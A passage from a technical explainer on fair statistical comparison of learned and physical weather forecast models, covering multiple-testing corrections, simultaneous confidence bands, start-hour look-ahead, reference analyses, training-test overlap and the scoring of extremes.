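The cells of a scorecard are not independent, because they all come from the same forecasts of the same weather. This dependence doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them occur in clusters. If twenty cells always moved together, the chance of any false positive among them would be 5%, the same as for a single cell, but all twenty would then be significant at once. A solid block of significant cells can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

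### About four independent results per experiment

Geer used the noise run, which differed from the control only in rounding errors, to estimate how many independent results a test of IFS provides. Paired differences in the RMSE of 500 hPa height were closely correlated with those in ACC, in wind and in height at other levels through most of the lower atmosphere. Only relative humidity was partly independent, with a correlation of about 0.5.

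Differences at neighbouring lead times were also correlated. The correlation with the day-five difference fell to 0.1 or less only at days one and ten. Differences in the two hemispheres were uncorrelated. Geer therefore counted four independent results per experiment, one for days three to six and one for days seven to ten in each hemisphere.

The count leaves out the tropics, the stratosphere and the first days of the forecast, where systematic errors matter more. A full scorecard probably contains more than four independent results, but far fewer than its number of cells. The number may also differ when a learned model is compared with a physical one, because their differences are less like random noise.

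This count treats improved scores on consecutive forecast days as one result. Even in the noise run, scores could look consistently better or worse for three or four forecast days in a row. Geer also divided that run into eight blocks of 230 forecasts. With two independent results per block in the northern hemisphere, there were 16 tests and a 56% chance of at least one false positive. One block showed a significant change, even though the test allowed for autocorrelation.

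The memorandum gives rules of thumb for the chance of at least one false positive: 1 in 6 for one experiment, 1 in 4 for two and 1 in 2 for three. But its own table gives 34% for two experiments, and Geer changed that figure to about 1 in 3 in the journal version. The figure for one experiment is also slightly low, since the chance is 19%, or about 1 in 5. Both figures may have come from the chance of *exactly* one false positive, which is 17% for one experiment (four tests) and 28% for two (eight tests).

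### What a count of wins can show

Papers on learned models often summarise a scorecard by counting wins. In an early example, Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast had a lower RMSE than Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, on 99.2% of 252 targets (nine variables at 28 lead times, from six hours to seven days). Pangu-Weather had the lower RMSE only for Z500 at 6 and 12 hours.

This count shows that GraphCast's lead was broad, but it is not 252 separate pieces of evidence. The team left out the south–north wind at 10 m because it is highly correlated with the west–east wind. If the targets formed four independent groups, one or the other of two equally accurate models would win all four by chance in one comparison out of eight.

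The size of the gaps is better evidence. GraphCast's errors for surface variables were around 10–20% lower over the first several days and 7–10% lower later. A year of twice-daily forecasts is usually enough to detect a gap of 1–2%, so chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large.

When two models are close, a count of wins can overstate the difference between them. Choi and Hong compared the learned ensembles Astra and GenCast by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole ensemble. Astra had the lower CRPS on 513 of 600 combinations of target and lead time in WeatherBench 2's scoring. But in Choi and Hong's own evaluation, the two models were statistically indistinguishable on 85% of combinations. From day three onwards, 12 of 500 differences were significant, all in Astra's favour. Two equally accurate models would produce about 25 significant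 differences in 500 uncorrected tests, and correlated combinations would tend to favour the same model.

Win counts can also change sharply between test years. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) compared a small learned ensemble with the operational version of GenCast. The small ensemble beat GenCast on 65% to 69% of targets in 2022, depending on the set of targets, and on 92% in 2020. Its average CRPS advantage was 2.2% in 2022 and 5.2% in 2020. When gaps are this small, a modest shift in the average can turn many related targets from losses into wins.

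The percentage also depends on which targets the table includes. Leaving out the 50 hPa level raises GraphCast's share of significant wins over HRES from 89.9% to 96.9%, and leaving out 100 hPa as well raises it to 99.7%. Removing the 50 hPa level takes 100 targets out of the total but leaves the number of significant wins at about 1,240.

Some counts of wins include ties. For example, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that a version of the learned ensemble FGN "matches or outperforms" GenCast on 91% of targets. The paper also reports the average improvement, 2.7%, and the largest, 9%, which are more informative than the count.

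### Fixing the primary scores in advance

Suppose a team compares a new model with an old one on four Z500 scores, one from each of Geer's groups. The table shows how much the RMSE fell, and its last column gives a band wide enough to allow for all four comparisons.

| Score | Fall in RMSE | Standard error | p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, day 5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.5 to 2.5% | 0.3 to 2.7% |
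| South, day 8 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.021 | 0.3 to 4.3% | −0.2 to 4.8% |
| North, day 5 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.028 | 0.1 to 2.1% | −0.1 to 2.3% |
| North, day 8 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | −1.0 to 3.0% | −1.5 to 3.5% |

Without correction, three of the four improvements are significant. If the team named the northern day-five score as its only primary score before running the forecasts, it has only one test to make, so the p-value of 0.028 is significant. The other scores can then suggest where else the model improved, but the team can't use them to decide whether it passed. If the team chose the primary score after seeing the table, it would still have to correct for all the scores it could have chosen.

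Geer recommends choosing a few scores in advance to represent the four groups. The number of experiments also matters, because testing three cloud-detection schemes and picking the one with a significant improvement would involve twelve independent results instead of four. A team could instead compare the three schemes with independent cloud observations first, then run one long forecast test of the best.

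An average over many targets also counts as a single test if the team defines it beforehand. Cheon's main score averages the percentage improvement in CRPS over seven variables and 19 lead times, but a gain in one variable can hide a loss in another.

### The Šidák correction

The Šidák correction makes each test stricter, so that the chance of any false positive in the whole set is 5%. If each test has a false positive rate of *a*, then (1 − *a*)<sup>N</sup> must equal 0.95, which gives

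*a* = 1 − 0.95<sup>1/N</sup>

For four tests, *a* is 0.0127, and only the southern day-five score in the table passes. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by *N*, which gives almost the same value here, 0.0125.

The number of independent tests, *N*, is hard to choose. Setting *N* to the number of cells is safe but usually far too strict. In earlier work on plots of forecast changes by latitude and height, Geer and colleagues assumed about 20 independent tests and raised the confidence level from 95% to 99.8%.

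Even treating all 1,380 cells as independent tests would not change the main result of the comparison between GraphCast and HRES. The significance threshold for *t* would rise from 1.96 to 4.1, but the published values for Z500 at 12 hours, two days and ten days are 30, 21 and 13 in GraphCast's favour. GraphCast's advantages in 100 hPa geopotential at 12 hours and ten days, with p-values of 0.0045 and 0.0088, would no longer be significant.

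As a rougher check, Geer also suggests comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Among twelve independent tests of equally accurate systems, there is a 34% chance of exactly one false positive, a 10% chance of exactly two and a 2% chance of three or more. A single significant improvement across three experiments is therefore weak evidence, while three would be hard to explain by chance.

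### Controlling the false discovery rate

A team that publishes a map or a large scorecard may accept a few false positives if they make up only a small share of its findings. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among all significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below 5% for independent tests:

1. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
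2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/*N*, the next with 0.05 × 2/*N*, and so on.
3. Find the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit.
4. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

In the four-score example, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The third p-value, 0.028, is below 0.0375, so three improvements are significant, compared with one under the Šidák correction. The procedure is more lenient because several small p-values together suggest that many of the differences are real. Martin and colleagues applied it to maps of score differences between learned models, with one test per grid point.

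For GraphCast and HRES, so many of the 1,380 results are significant that the limit would be about 0.045 or higher. The two advantages in 100 hPa geopotential that fail the strictest Šidák test would pass. Some of the remaining cells may still be wrong, because the 5% applies to the whole set of findings. The procedure generally works when tests are positively correlated, but a chance difference can still fill a whole region of a map.

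### Simultaneous confidence bands

Scores usually appear as curves against lead time, with a confidence interval at each point. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one lead time chosen in advance, but the chance that *all* the intervals contain their true values is lower. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) calculated that for ten scores with 90% intervals, this chance was below 60% even when the correlation between the estimates was 0.6.

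A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with the stated probability. Pohle and colleagues build one kind, called a sup-t band, from a block bootstrap:

1. Resample blocks of start times, keeping all variables and lead times for each start time together.
2. Recalculate every score difference or skill score in each resample, and estimate its standard error as in any block bootstrap.
3. In each resample, find the score that moved furthest from its original value, measured in standard errors.
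4. For a 95% band, take the 95th percentile of these largest movements and use it in place of 1.96.

The resamples preserve the correlations between scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how many are independent. If the four scores in the example are independent, the multiplier is 2.49, which gives the bands in the table. Only the southern day-five band excludes zero. The multiplier would be smaller if the scores were correlated.

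The bootstrap tends to underestimate standard errors when scores are autocorrelated. For forecast data, Pohle and colleagues therefore recommend the slightly wider Bonferroni band, which takes its multiplier from the number of scores. In one set of their simulations, with 400 start times, 24 skill scores and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, nominal 90% Bonferroni bands contained all the true values 81–84% of the time, compared with 74–78% for sup-t bands and about 16% for ordinary intervals.

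They also used the method to compare forecasts of European two-metre temperature in 2022 at 31 lead times. An ensemble that combined Pangu-Weather with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty was significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours, with no significant difference in between. Counting wins across all lead times would have hidden this pattern. For maps with 35,200 grid points, they treated the bands as exploratory because the theory does not cover so many scores from one year of forecasts.

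### The cost in power

Stricter tests miss more real differences. The next table applies the Šidák correction to a test that would have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference if it were the only test. The last column continues the earlier planning example, in which a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference.

| Independent tests | Limit for *t* | Chance of detecting the difference | Effective forecasts needed for 80% |
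|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 80% | 280 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 62% | 400 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 53% | 460 |
| 12 | 2.86 | 48% | 490 |
| 1,380 | 4.12 | 9% | 890 |

The number of forecasts needed increases substantially from one test to four, then grows slowly as more tests are added. In this example, a year of twice-daily forecasts is at best just enough for one primary score. With four, the team would need nearly a year and a half of forecasts to have the same chance of detecting a 2% difference in any one of them.

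## Evaluation choices that make a learned model look better

The measured difference between two models is their true difference plus two kinds of error. Chance error comes from the particular weather in the test period and shrinks as the effective number of independent forecasts grows. Systematic error comes from how the team set up the comparison. Adding forecasts doesn't reduce it, but does make the measured difference look more certain.

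Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the evaluation set-up lowers one model's RMSE by 3%. Suppose also that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12% of the RMSE, as in the Xaurora example. With 28 independent start times, the standard error is 2.3% and *t* is about 1.3, so the difference is not significant. With 280 effective forecasts, the standard error falls to 0.7% and *t* rises to 4.2, so the difference would be highly significant even though the models are equally good.

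Smoothing gives a model a systematic advantage, and an all-date climatology systematically inflates the ACC. With few start times or many uncorrected statistical tests, a model can appear better by chance. The choice of start hour, reference data, initial conditions, test years and cases can also determine which model appears better.

### Start hour and look-ahead

ERA5 uses observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, so its states at 00 and 12 UTC include observations made up to nine hours later. At 06 and 18 UTC, this look-ahead is three hours, the same as for HRES at any start time.

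A learned model that starts from ERA5 at 00 or 12 UTC thus has up to six more hours of observations than HRES. Lam and colleagues tested the effect by starting GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC as well as at 00 and 12 UTC. The forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC were more accurate, and the gain persisted at long lead times. Rasp and colleagues put the difference in RMSE at up to 5%. This is plausible because, in Geer's study, a two-hour change in lead time corresponded to about 2% of the five-day Z500 error. Starting six hours later would therefore reduce the error by about 6%, and six extra hours of observations should not reduce it by much more.

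In forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC, GraphCast's RMSE for Z500 was about 7–14% lower than HRES's. Look-ahead cannot explain that lead, but it could fully explain a lead of a few percent in forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC. Readers can detect the problem by checking the start hours and the source of each model's initial conditions. It does not affect comparisons between two learned models that both start from ERA5 at the same hour, because they have the same look-ahead.

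For a fair comparison with HRES, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC and scored it every 12 hours, so the target times were also 06 and 18 UTC. A six-hour forecast from 06 UTC would have been scored at 12 UTC, for which ERA5 uses observations until 21 UTC and the HRES analysis only until 15 UTC. They thought this difference could make GraphCast's task harder than that of HRES.

Rasp and colleagues point out that this solution may put HRES at a small disadvantage, because ECMWF's analyses for 06 and 18 UTC go through fewer assimilation cycles than those for 00 and 12 UTC. HRES forecasts from 06 and 18 UTC also end after 3.75 days. WeatherBench 2 uses 00 and 12 UTC because some of its main baselines, including ECMWF's ensemble, were available only for those hours.

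WeatherBench 2 offers another remedy, a set of IFS forecasts that ECMWF started from ERA5. These have the same look-ahead and reference data as most learned models. But they use the 2016 version of IFS on a 0.25° grid, so they should be less accurate than the operational HRES of 2020. A learned model that beats them may not beat the forecast that ECMWF issued.

### Which analysis to use as the truth

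Scoring HRES against ERA5 adds the difference between ERA5 and HRES's own analysis to the forecast error. If this difference is typically 0.5 °C and unrelated to the forecast error *e*, the measured RMSE is √(*e*² + 0.5²).

| True forecast error | Measured against the other analysis | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.50 °C | – |
| 0.5 °C | 0.71 °C | 41% |
| 1 °C | 1.12 °C | 12% |
| 2 °C | 2.06 °C | 3% |

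The penalty is systematic and matters most in the first days of a forecast. Rasp and colleagues found this pattern in real forecasts, although the difference in two-metre temperature persisted at longer lead times, which they attribute to a probable bias between the HRES analysis and ERA5.

WeatherBench 2 and the GraphCast evaluation score each model against its own analysis, to avoid penalizing it for differences from another model's analysis. They score HRES against the initial states of later HRES forecasts. These states differ slightly from ECMWF's official analysis, which includes an extra surface step, so very short-range scores for surface temperature need particular caution.

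One objection to this method, raised earlier, is that a forecast shares some systematic errors with its own centre's analysis. GraphCast likewise learned to reproduce ERA5, including its mistakes. One reference may also be easier to predict than the other, which would make the scores differ even for equally good models.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, examined the second objection with the WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020. They used two versions each of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, one started from ERA5 and the other from the IFS analysis, and scored each version against the analysis it started from. To limit the effect of smoothing, they turned every model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, then measured skill relative to climatology.

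The skill of the IFS and ERA5 versions differed by no more than 0.018 in 29 of 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time. The exception was Pangu-Weather's one-day forecasts of two-metre temperature, with a skill of 0.843 for the IFS version and 0.865 for the ERA5 version. Gneiting and colleagues call the agreement superb. When skill is this high, however, a small gap can mean a substantial relative difference in error. Here the error was 15.7% of climatology's for the IFS version and 13.5% for the ERA5 version, so it was about a sixth larger with the IFS data. Scoring each model against its own analysis therefore seems reasonable at longer lead times but questionable for two-metre temperature on the first day.

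A simple check is to score both models against both analyses. For sea-level pressure and 10 m wind speed, Gneiting and colleagues generally found that GraphCast ranked first, Pangu-Weather second and HRES third, whichever analysis was the reference. For 2 m temperature, the order depended on the reference. If a ranking changes in this way, the paper should report both results and not declare a winner.

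### Station observations as a third reference

Station observations provide a reference that doesn't come from a forecast model. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of 10 m wind speed up to three days ahead, using forecasts from 2016 to 2022 and 12 stations among fjords, mountains and open coast. They also scored the same models against ERA5 at the station locations.

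| Model | RMSE against ERA5 (m/s) | RMSE against stations (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.31 | 2.89 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 |
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 |

GraphCast's error was 13% lower than that of HRES when measured against ERA5, but about 2% higher when measured against the stations. The comparison against ERA5 favored the learned models because both were trained on ERA5 and initialized from it, while HRES used ERA5 for neither purpose.

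ERA5 itself had an RMSE of 2.71 m/s against the stations, so even a perfect forecast of ERA5 would have had nearly as large an error as the real forecasts. Much of this error arises because a grid cell about 28 km from north to south cannot represent the wind at one point in a fjord. CARRA1, a regional reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid, had an RMSE of 2.41 m/s.

A rough calculation shows how the ranking could reverse. If a model's departures from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's own errors, the mean squares of the two would add up. GraphCast's RMSE against the stations would then be √(2.71² + 1.14²) = 2.94 m/s, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. For HRES the same calculation gives 3.01 m/s, but they measured 2.89 m/s. Some of HRES's departures from ERA5, which count as errors in the first column, apparently brought it closer to the real wind.

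The differences between models at the stations were small, and their significance depends on the resampling method. Chen and colleagues resampled blocks of days to test whether the differences would hold at the same stations in other weather, and all three pairwise differences were significant. They also resampled the 12 stations to test whether the differences would hold at other stations in the region, though so few stations provide little evidence about that. In this second test, only the difference between FourCastNet 3 and HRES was significant.

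Scores against station observations avoid favouring either model's analysis, but they include local effects that no global model can resolve, which make real differences between models harder to see. They work best as a supplement to scores against analyses, particularly for wind and temperature near the ground.

### Reanalysis and operational initial conditions

ERA5 is released with a delay of several days, so a learned model that starts from it produces a forecast that nobody could have issued in time. Starting from an operational analysis instead is a more realistic test, but it can worsen the forecasts of a model that was not trained on such data, as ECMWF found with AIFS when it changed the IFS analysis. Developers therefore often fine-tune their models by briefly continuing the training on operational analyses.

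Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with learned models in both situations. When GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 and HRES from its own analysis, the ranking for two-metre temperature changed with the reference and the lead time, and the differences from HRES were not significant at very many grid points. They concluded that the different initial conditions masked the differences between the models.

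The ranking became clear when all three models started from the IFS analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast was the most accurate for all three surface variables at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. HRES was more accurate than Pangu-Weather for temperature at two metres but generally less accurate for pressure and wind. GraphCast's result is fairly strong evidence of its skill because using the IFS analysis should, if anything, favour HRES.

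The effect of the initial conditions alone is harder to isolate. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the versions that started from ERA5 did better, most noticeably in GraphCast's one-day forecasts of temperature at two metres. Neither version was consistently better when scored against the IFS analysis. Starting from the IFS analysis matches a model's initial conditions to that reference, but starting from ERA5 gives it information from observations made further past the start time. Gneiting and colleagues describe the IFS versions as fine-tuned on the IFS analysis, so the two versions of each model differed in more than their starting data.

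The cleanest comparison starts every model from the same initial conditions and scores them against the same reference. A paper that starts its model from ERA5 should present the result as a test of the model, not as proof that the model would beat an operational forecast in daily use.

### Test years that the model has already seen

A learned model can partly memorise its training data, so its scores may be better for training years than for new weather. Like look-ahead, this advantage is systematic, so adding more forecasts from the same years does not remove it.

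Test data can overlap with training data even when they come from a different source. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) warn that rain gauge records from the training years are not an independent test, because they measure the same weather. Testing on a new region does not help either if the model was trained on global data, since that data already covers every region in those years.

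A test year is also no longer independent if a team uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally accurate, and chance typically shifts each version's average score by 0.7%, independently of the others. The version with the best score will then look about 1.1% better than it really is. A longer test period reduces this bias, and scoring the chosen version on a year that wasn't used to choose it removes the bias. Aitken and colleagues add that if AI agents design the model, people need a way to confirm that the agents did not use the test data.

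The effect of overlap between training and test years is difficult to measure because some years are harder to predict than others. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six learned models and IFS on the local start of the Indian monsoon. The monsoon starts once a year, so the years after most models' training period, 2019 to 2024, contain only six onsets at each location. The team therefore scored the models in four periods, some inside and some outside the training years. One period included 1965 to 1978, which most of the models were not trained on, although initial conditions from before the satellite era are less accurate.

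Most models gave similar results in all periods, with the exception of FuXi-S2S, which was trained on 1950 to 2016. In the three later years with available forecasts, its 15-day probability forecasts did worse than climatology on one standard score. It did better over 2004 to 2021, but 13 of those 18 years were in its training set. This may be a sign of overfitting, but Masiwal and colleagues note that the small sample of three years could also explain the result.

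The reference forecast also changed between periods. The ranked probability score of climatology, where lower is better, was about 0.5 in 2019–2024 and 0.75 in 2004–2021. A model that scored 0.45 in both periods would have a skill of 10% in 2019–2024 and 40% in 2004–2021. Training overlap would not explain this difference.

One solution is to compare the learned model with a physical model in both sets of years, because a year that is hard to forecast affects both models. Chen and colleagues did this in Norway. They first compared each learned model's RMSE inside and outside its training years, going back to 2010, and found no significant change. For GraphCast, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.14 to +0.05 m/s with seven-day blocks. That test could easily miss an effect as large as the 0.05 m/s gap between the models.

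Their yearly differences from HRES are more precise. GraphCast's RMSE was on average 0.02 m/s higher than that of HRES in 2016 and 2017, which were in its training data, and 0.05 m/s higher from 2018 to 2022. For FourCastNet 3, the gap was 0.02 m/s in 2016, its last training year, and averaged 0.08 m/s afterwards. The team saw no consistent upward trend, but both models were closer to HRES in the years they had trained on. Overlap between training and test years could produce this pattern, but so could ECMWF's upgrades to HRES during the period. The change is only 1–2% of the RMSE.

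GraphCast's original evaluation shows how to keep test data from influencing a model's development. Lam and colleagues trained on data from 1979 to 2015 and used 2016 and 2017 to choose the model's design and settings. They froze these choices before they or the training software had access to data from 2018 onwards. For the final tests, they trained four versions on data up to the end of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and scored each version only on years after its training data ended.

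### Choosing a region or month after seeing the results

A large evaluation nearly always includes some cases in which the model that is worse overall does better. The Brazilian comparison by Rowell and Kupssinskü covers 1,920 combinations of region, month, variable and lead time. GraphCast's worst result, mentioned earlier, was a 52% higher RMSE for five-day forecasts of Z500 over southern Brazil in July 2024. The paper reports this as a skill score of 47.91%, where 100% means the two models are equally accurate. For two-day forecasts in the same region in January 2025, GraphCast's RMSE was 35% lower than the other model's.

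In the paired test for July, GraphCast's RMSE was higher by an average of 26.0 m²/s², or 2.7 m in height, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The differences had a standard deviation of 11.3 m over 61 forecasts. With the study's correction for autocorrelation, the 95% interval for the mean difference is about −1 to +6 m.

HRES does better in both July results, but they differ in size because the skill score uses a pooled RMSE, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate. For example, suppose HRES has an error of 15 m in each of ten forecasts, while GraphCast has an error of 14 m in nine and 58 m in the tenth. GraphCast's pooled RMSE is 51% higher, even though its error is smaller in nine of the ten forecasts. Its error is larger by 3.4 m on average, with a standard error of 4.4 m, so the difference is far from significant. A plot of the July errors by start date would show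 whether a few bad forecasts had a similar effect in Brazil.

Over the four months combined, GraphCast's average five-day error was instead 0.4 m lower than that of HRES, though again the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.57). July contributed a quarter of the forecasts and a difference of +2.7 m, so the other three months must have averaged about −1.4 m. An author could therefore report a large loss for GraphCast, a small gain or no clear difference from the same set of forecasts.

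Rowell and Kupssinskü treat the skill score as the more powerful measure because it pools all the grid points. But grid points in one region share the same weather, so using more of them adds little independent evidence. The July deficit may still be real, since all four regions showed a smaller deficit in forecasts two days ahead.

Readers should be wary when a team highlights one region or month without saying when they chose it. The fair approach is to fix these choices before scoring and publish all the results. If the team later changes a region, threshold or lead time, Aitken and colleagues recommend reporting the scores under both definitions.

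### Scoring only the extremes that occurred

Scoring a model's heatwave forecasts only on days when heatwaves occurred favours models that predict extremes too often, because the score includes every heatwave they missed but none of their false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Including more heatwaves in the sample does not reduce the bias.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* measures the effect for record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. It compares HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora for 708 start times, using the IFS analysis as the truth. The next table shows its results for heat, converted to numbers per 100 records that occurred and combined across lead times from one to ten days.

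| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also had by far the most false alarms. It generally had the lowest mean squared error for heat, cold and wind at every lead time when only the records that occurred were scored. But it was considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times on a threshold-weighted error that includes false alarms.

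The second score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the forecast and the observed value are each 1 °C from the threshold, on opposite sides, a miss adds 1 to the threshold-weighted error and a false alarm adds 3. This favours the cautious forecasts that learned models tend to make. False alarms accounted for between 65% and 86% of the error of HRES, depending on the type of record.

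A third method first corrects each model's tendency to predict extremes too often or too rarely. After this correction, HRES no longer had a consistent advantage over the learned models. A further analysis found that the forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's containing the least. The rankings disagreed mostly because the models predicted extremes at different rates. The confidence intervals treat scores as independent in space and time, so small gaps between models remain uncertain.

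Scoring only the cases where extremes were observed can also favour a learned model. At the Norwegian stations, HRES had the lowest error over all cases. When Chen and colleagues kept only observed winds of at least 10.8 m/s, FourCastNet 3 had the lowest error, with an RMSE of 5.77 m/s compared with 6.05 m/s for HRES. All three models underestimated the wind, but FourCastNet 3 did so least. A model that forecasts stronger winds everywhere would gain from this selection.

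A fair evaluation scores every forecast in a fixed period. Masiwal and colleagues started their monsoon forecasts on fixed dates, twice a week from the beginning of May, so a forecast could predict the onset too early. If they had started each forecast a set number of days before the known onset, they would have hidden many of these false alarms. Reporting correct forecasts, misses and false alarms separately also lets users decide which mistakes are worse for them.

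### Choices that work against learned models

Several common choices favour the physical model. Using the IFS analysis as the truth for all models gives HRES an advantage, because both come from the same forecasting system. Rowell and Kupssinskü acknowledge this advantage in their study but could not estimate its size from their data. The comparison of record-breaking extremes has the same limitation.

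In the original evaluation, the mismatch in start hours from day four onwards would also have made GraphCast's lead over HRES look slightly smaller than it was. At shorter lead times, HRES had tended to be more accurate when started at 00 and 12 UTC. This accuracy gap was shrinking with lead time and seemed likely to settle below 2%.

Like blurring, coarsening the forecasts before scoring lowers the RMSE of a detailed physical forecast more than that of an already smooth one. It also hides any real skill a learned model has at small scales. But coarsening can hurt the physical model too. Chen and colleagues scored HRES on a 0.25° grid instead of its native 0.1° grid, and note that this may have affected its results for strong winds. Where local detail matters, a paper should report scores on both the native and the common grid.

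Chen and colleagues used one random member of FourCastNet 3, a learned ensemble, rather than the ensemble mean, which is smoother and usually has a lower RMSE. This is a fair way to compare individual forecasts, but it understates how accurate the full ensemble could be.

These disadvantages do not reliably cancel the advantages described above. The size of each effect depends on the variable and lead time, so a team has to rerun the comparison with the choice changed to measure it.

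### What a paper should report

Aitken and colleagues propose a checklist for forecasts intended for farmers, and much of it also applies to comparisons of global models. For other researchers to check its scores, a paper should report:

- the source of each model's initial conditions, the start hours and the look-ahead
- the reference data for each model, and the main results against a second reference
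- the years used for training, for choosing between versions and for testing, and how many versions the team scored on the test years
- the exact model versions, including any fine-tuning, upgrades during the test period or differences from the real-time system
- every start time, with each model's score for it, so that others can repeat the paired test
- the scoring grid, latitude weights, averaging method and climatology, and any smoothing or coarsening
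- which regions, months, lead times and thresholds the team fixed in advance, and which it changed later
- for extremes, the number of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms among all forecasts
- the confidence interval for each main difference, with the correction for autocorrelation and the number of comparisons
- where to find the evaluation code and data.
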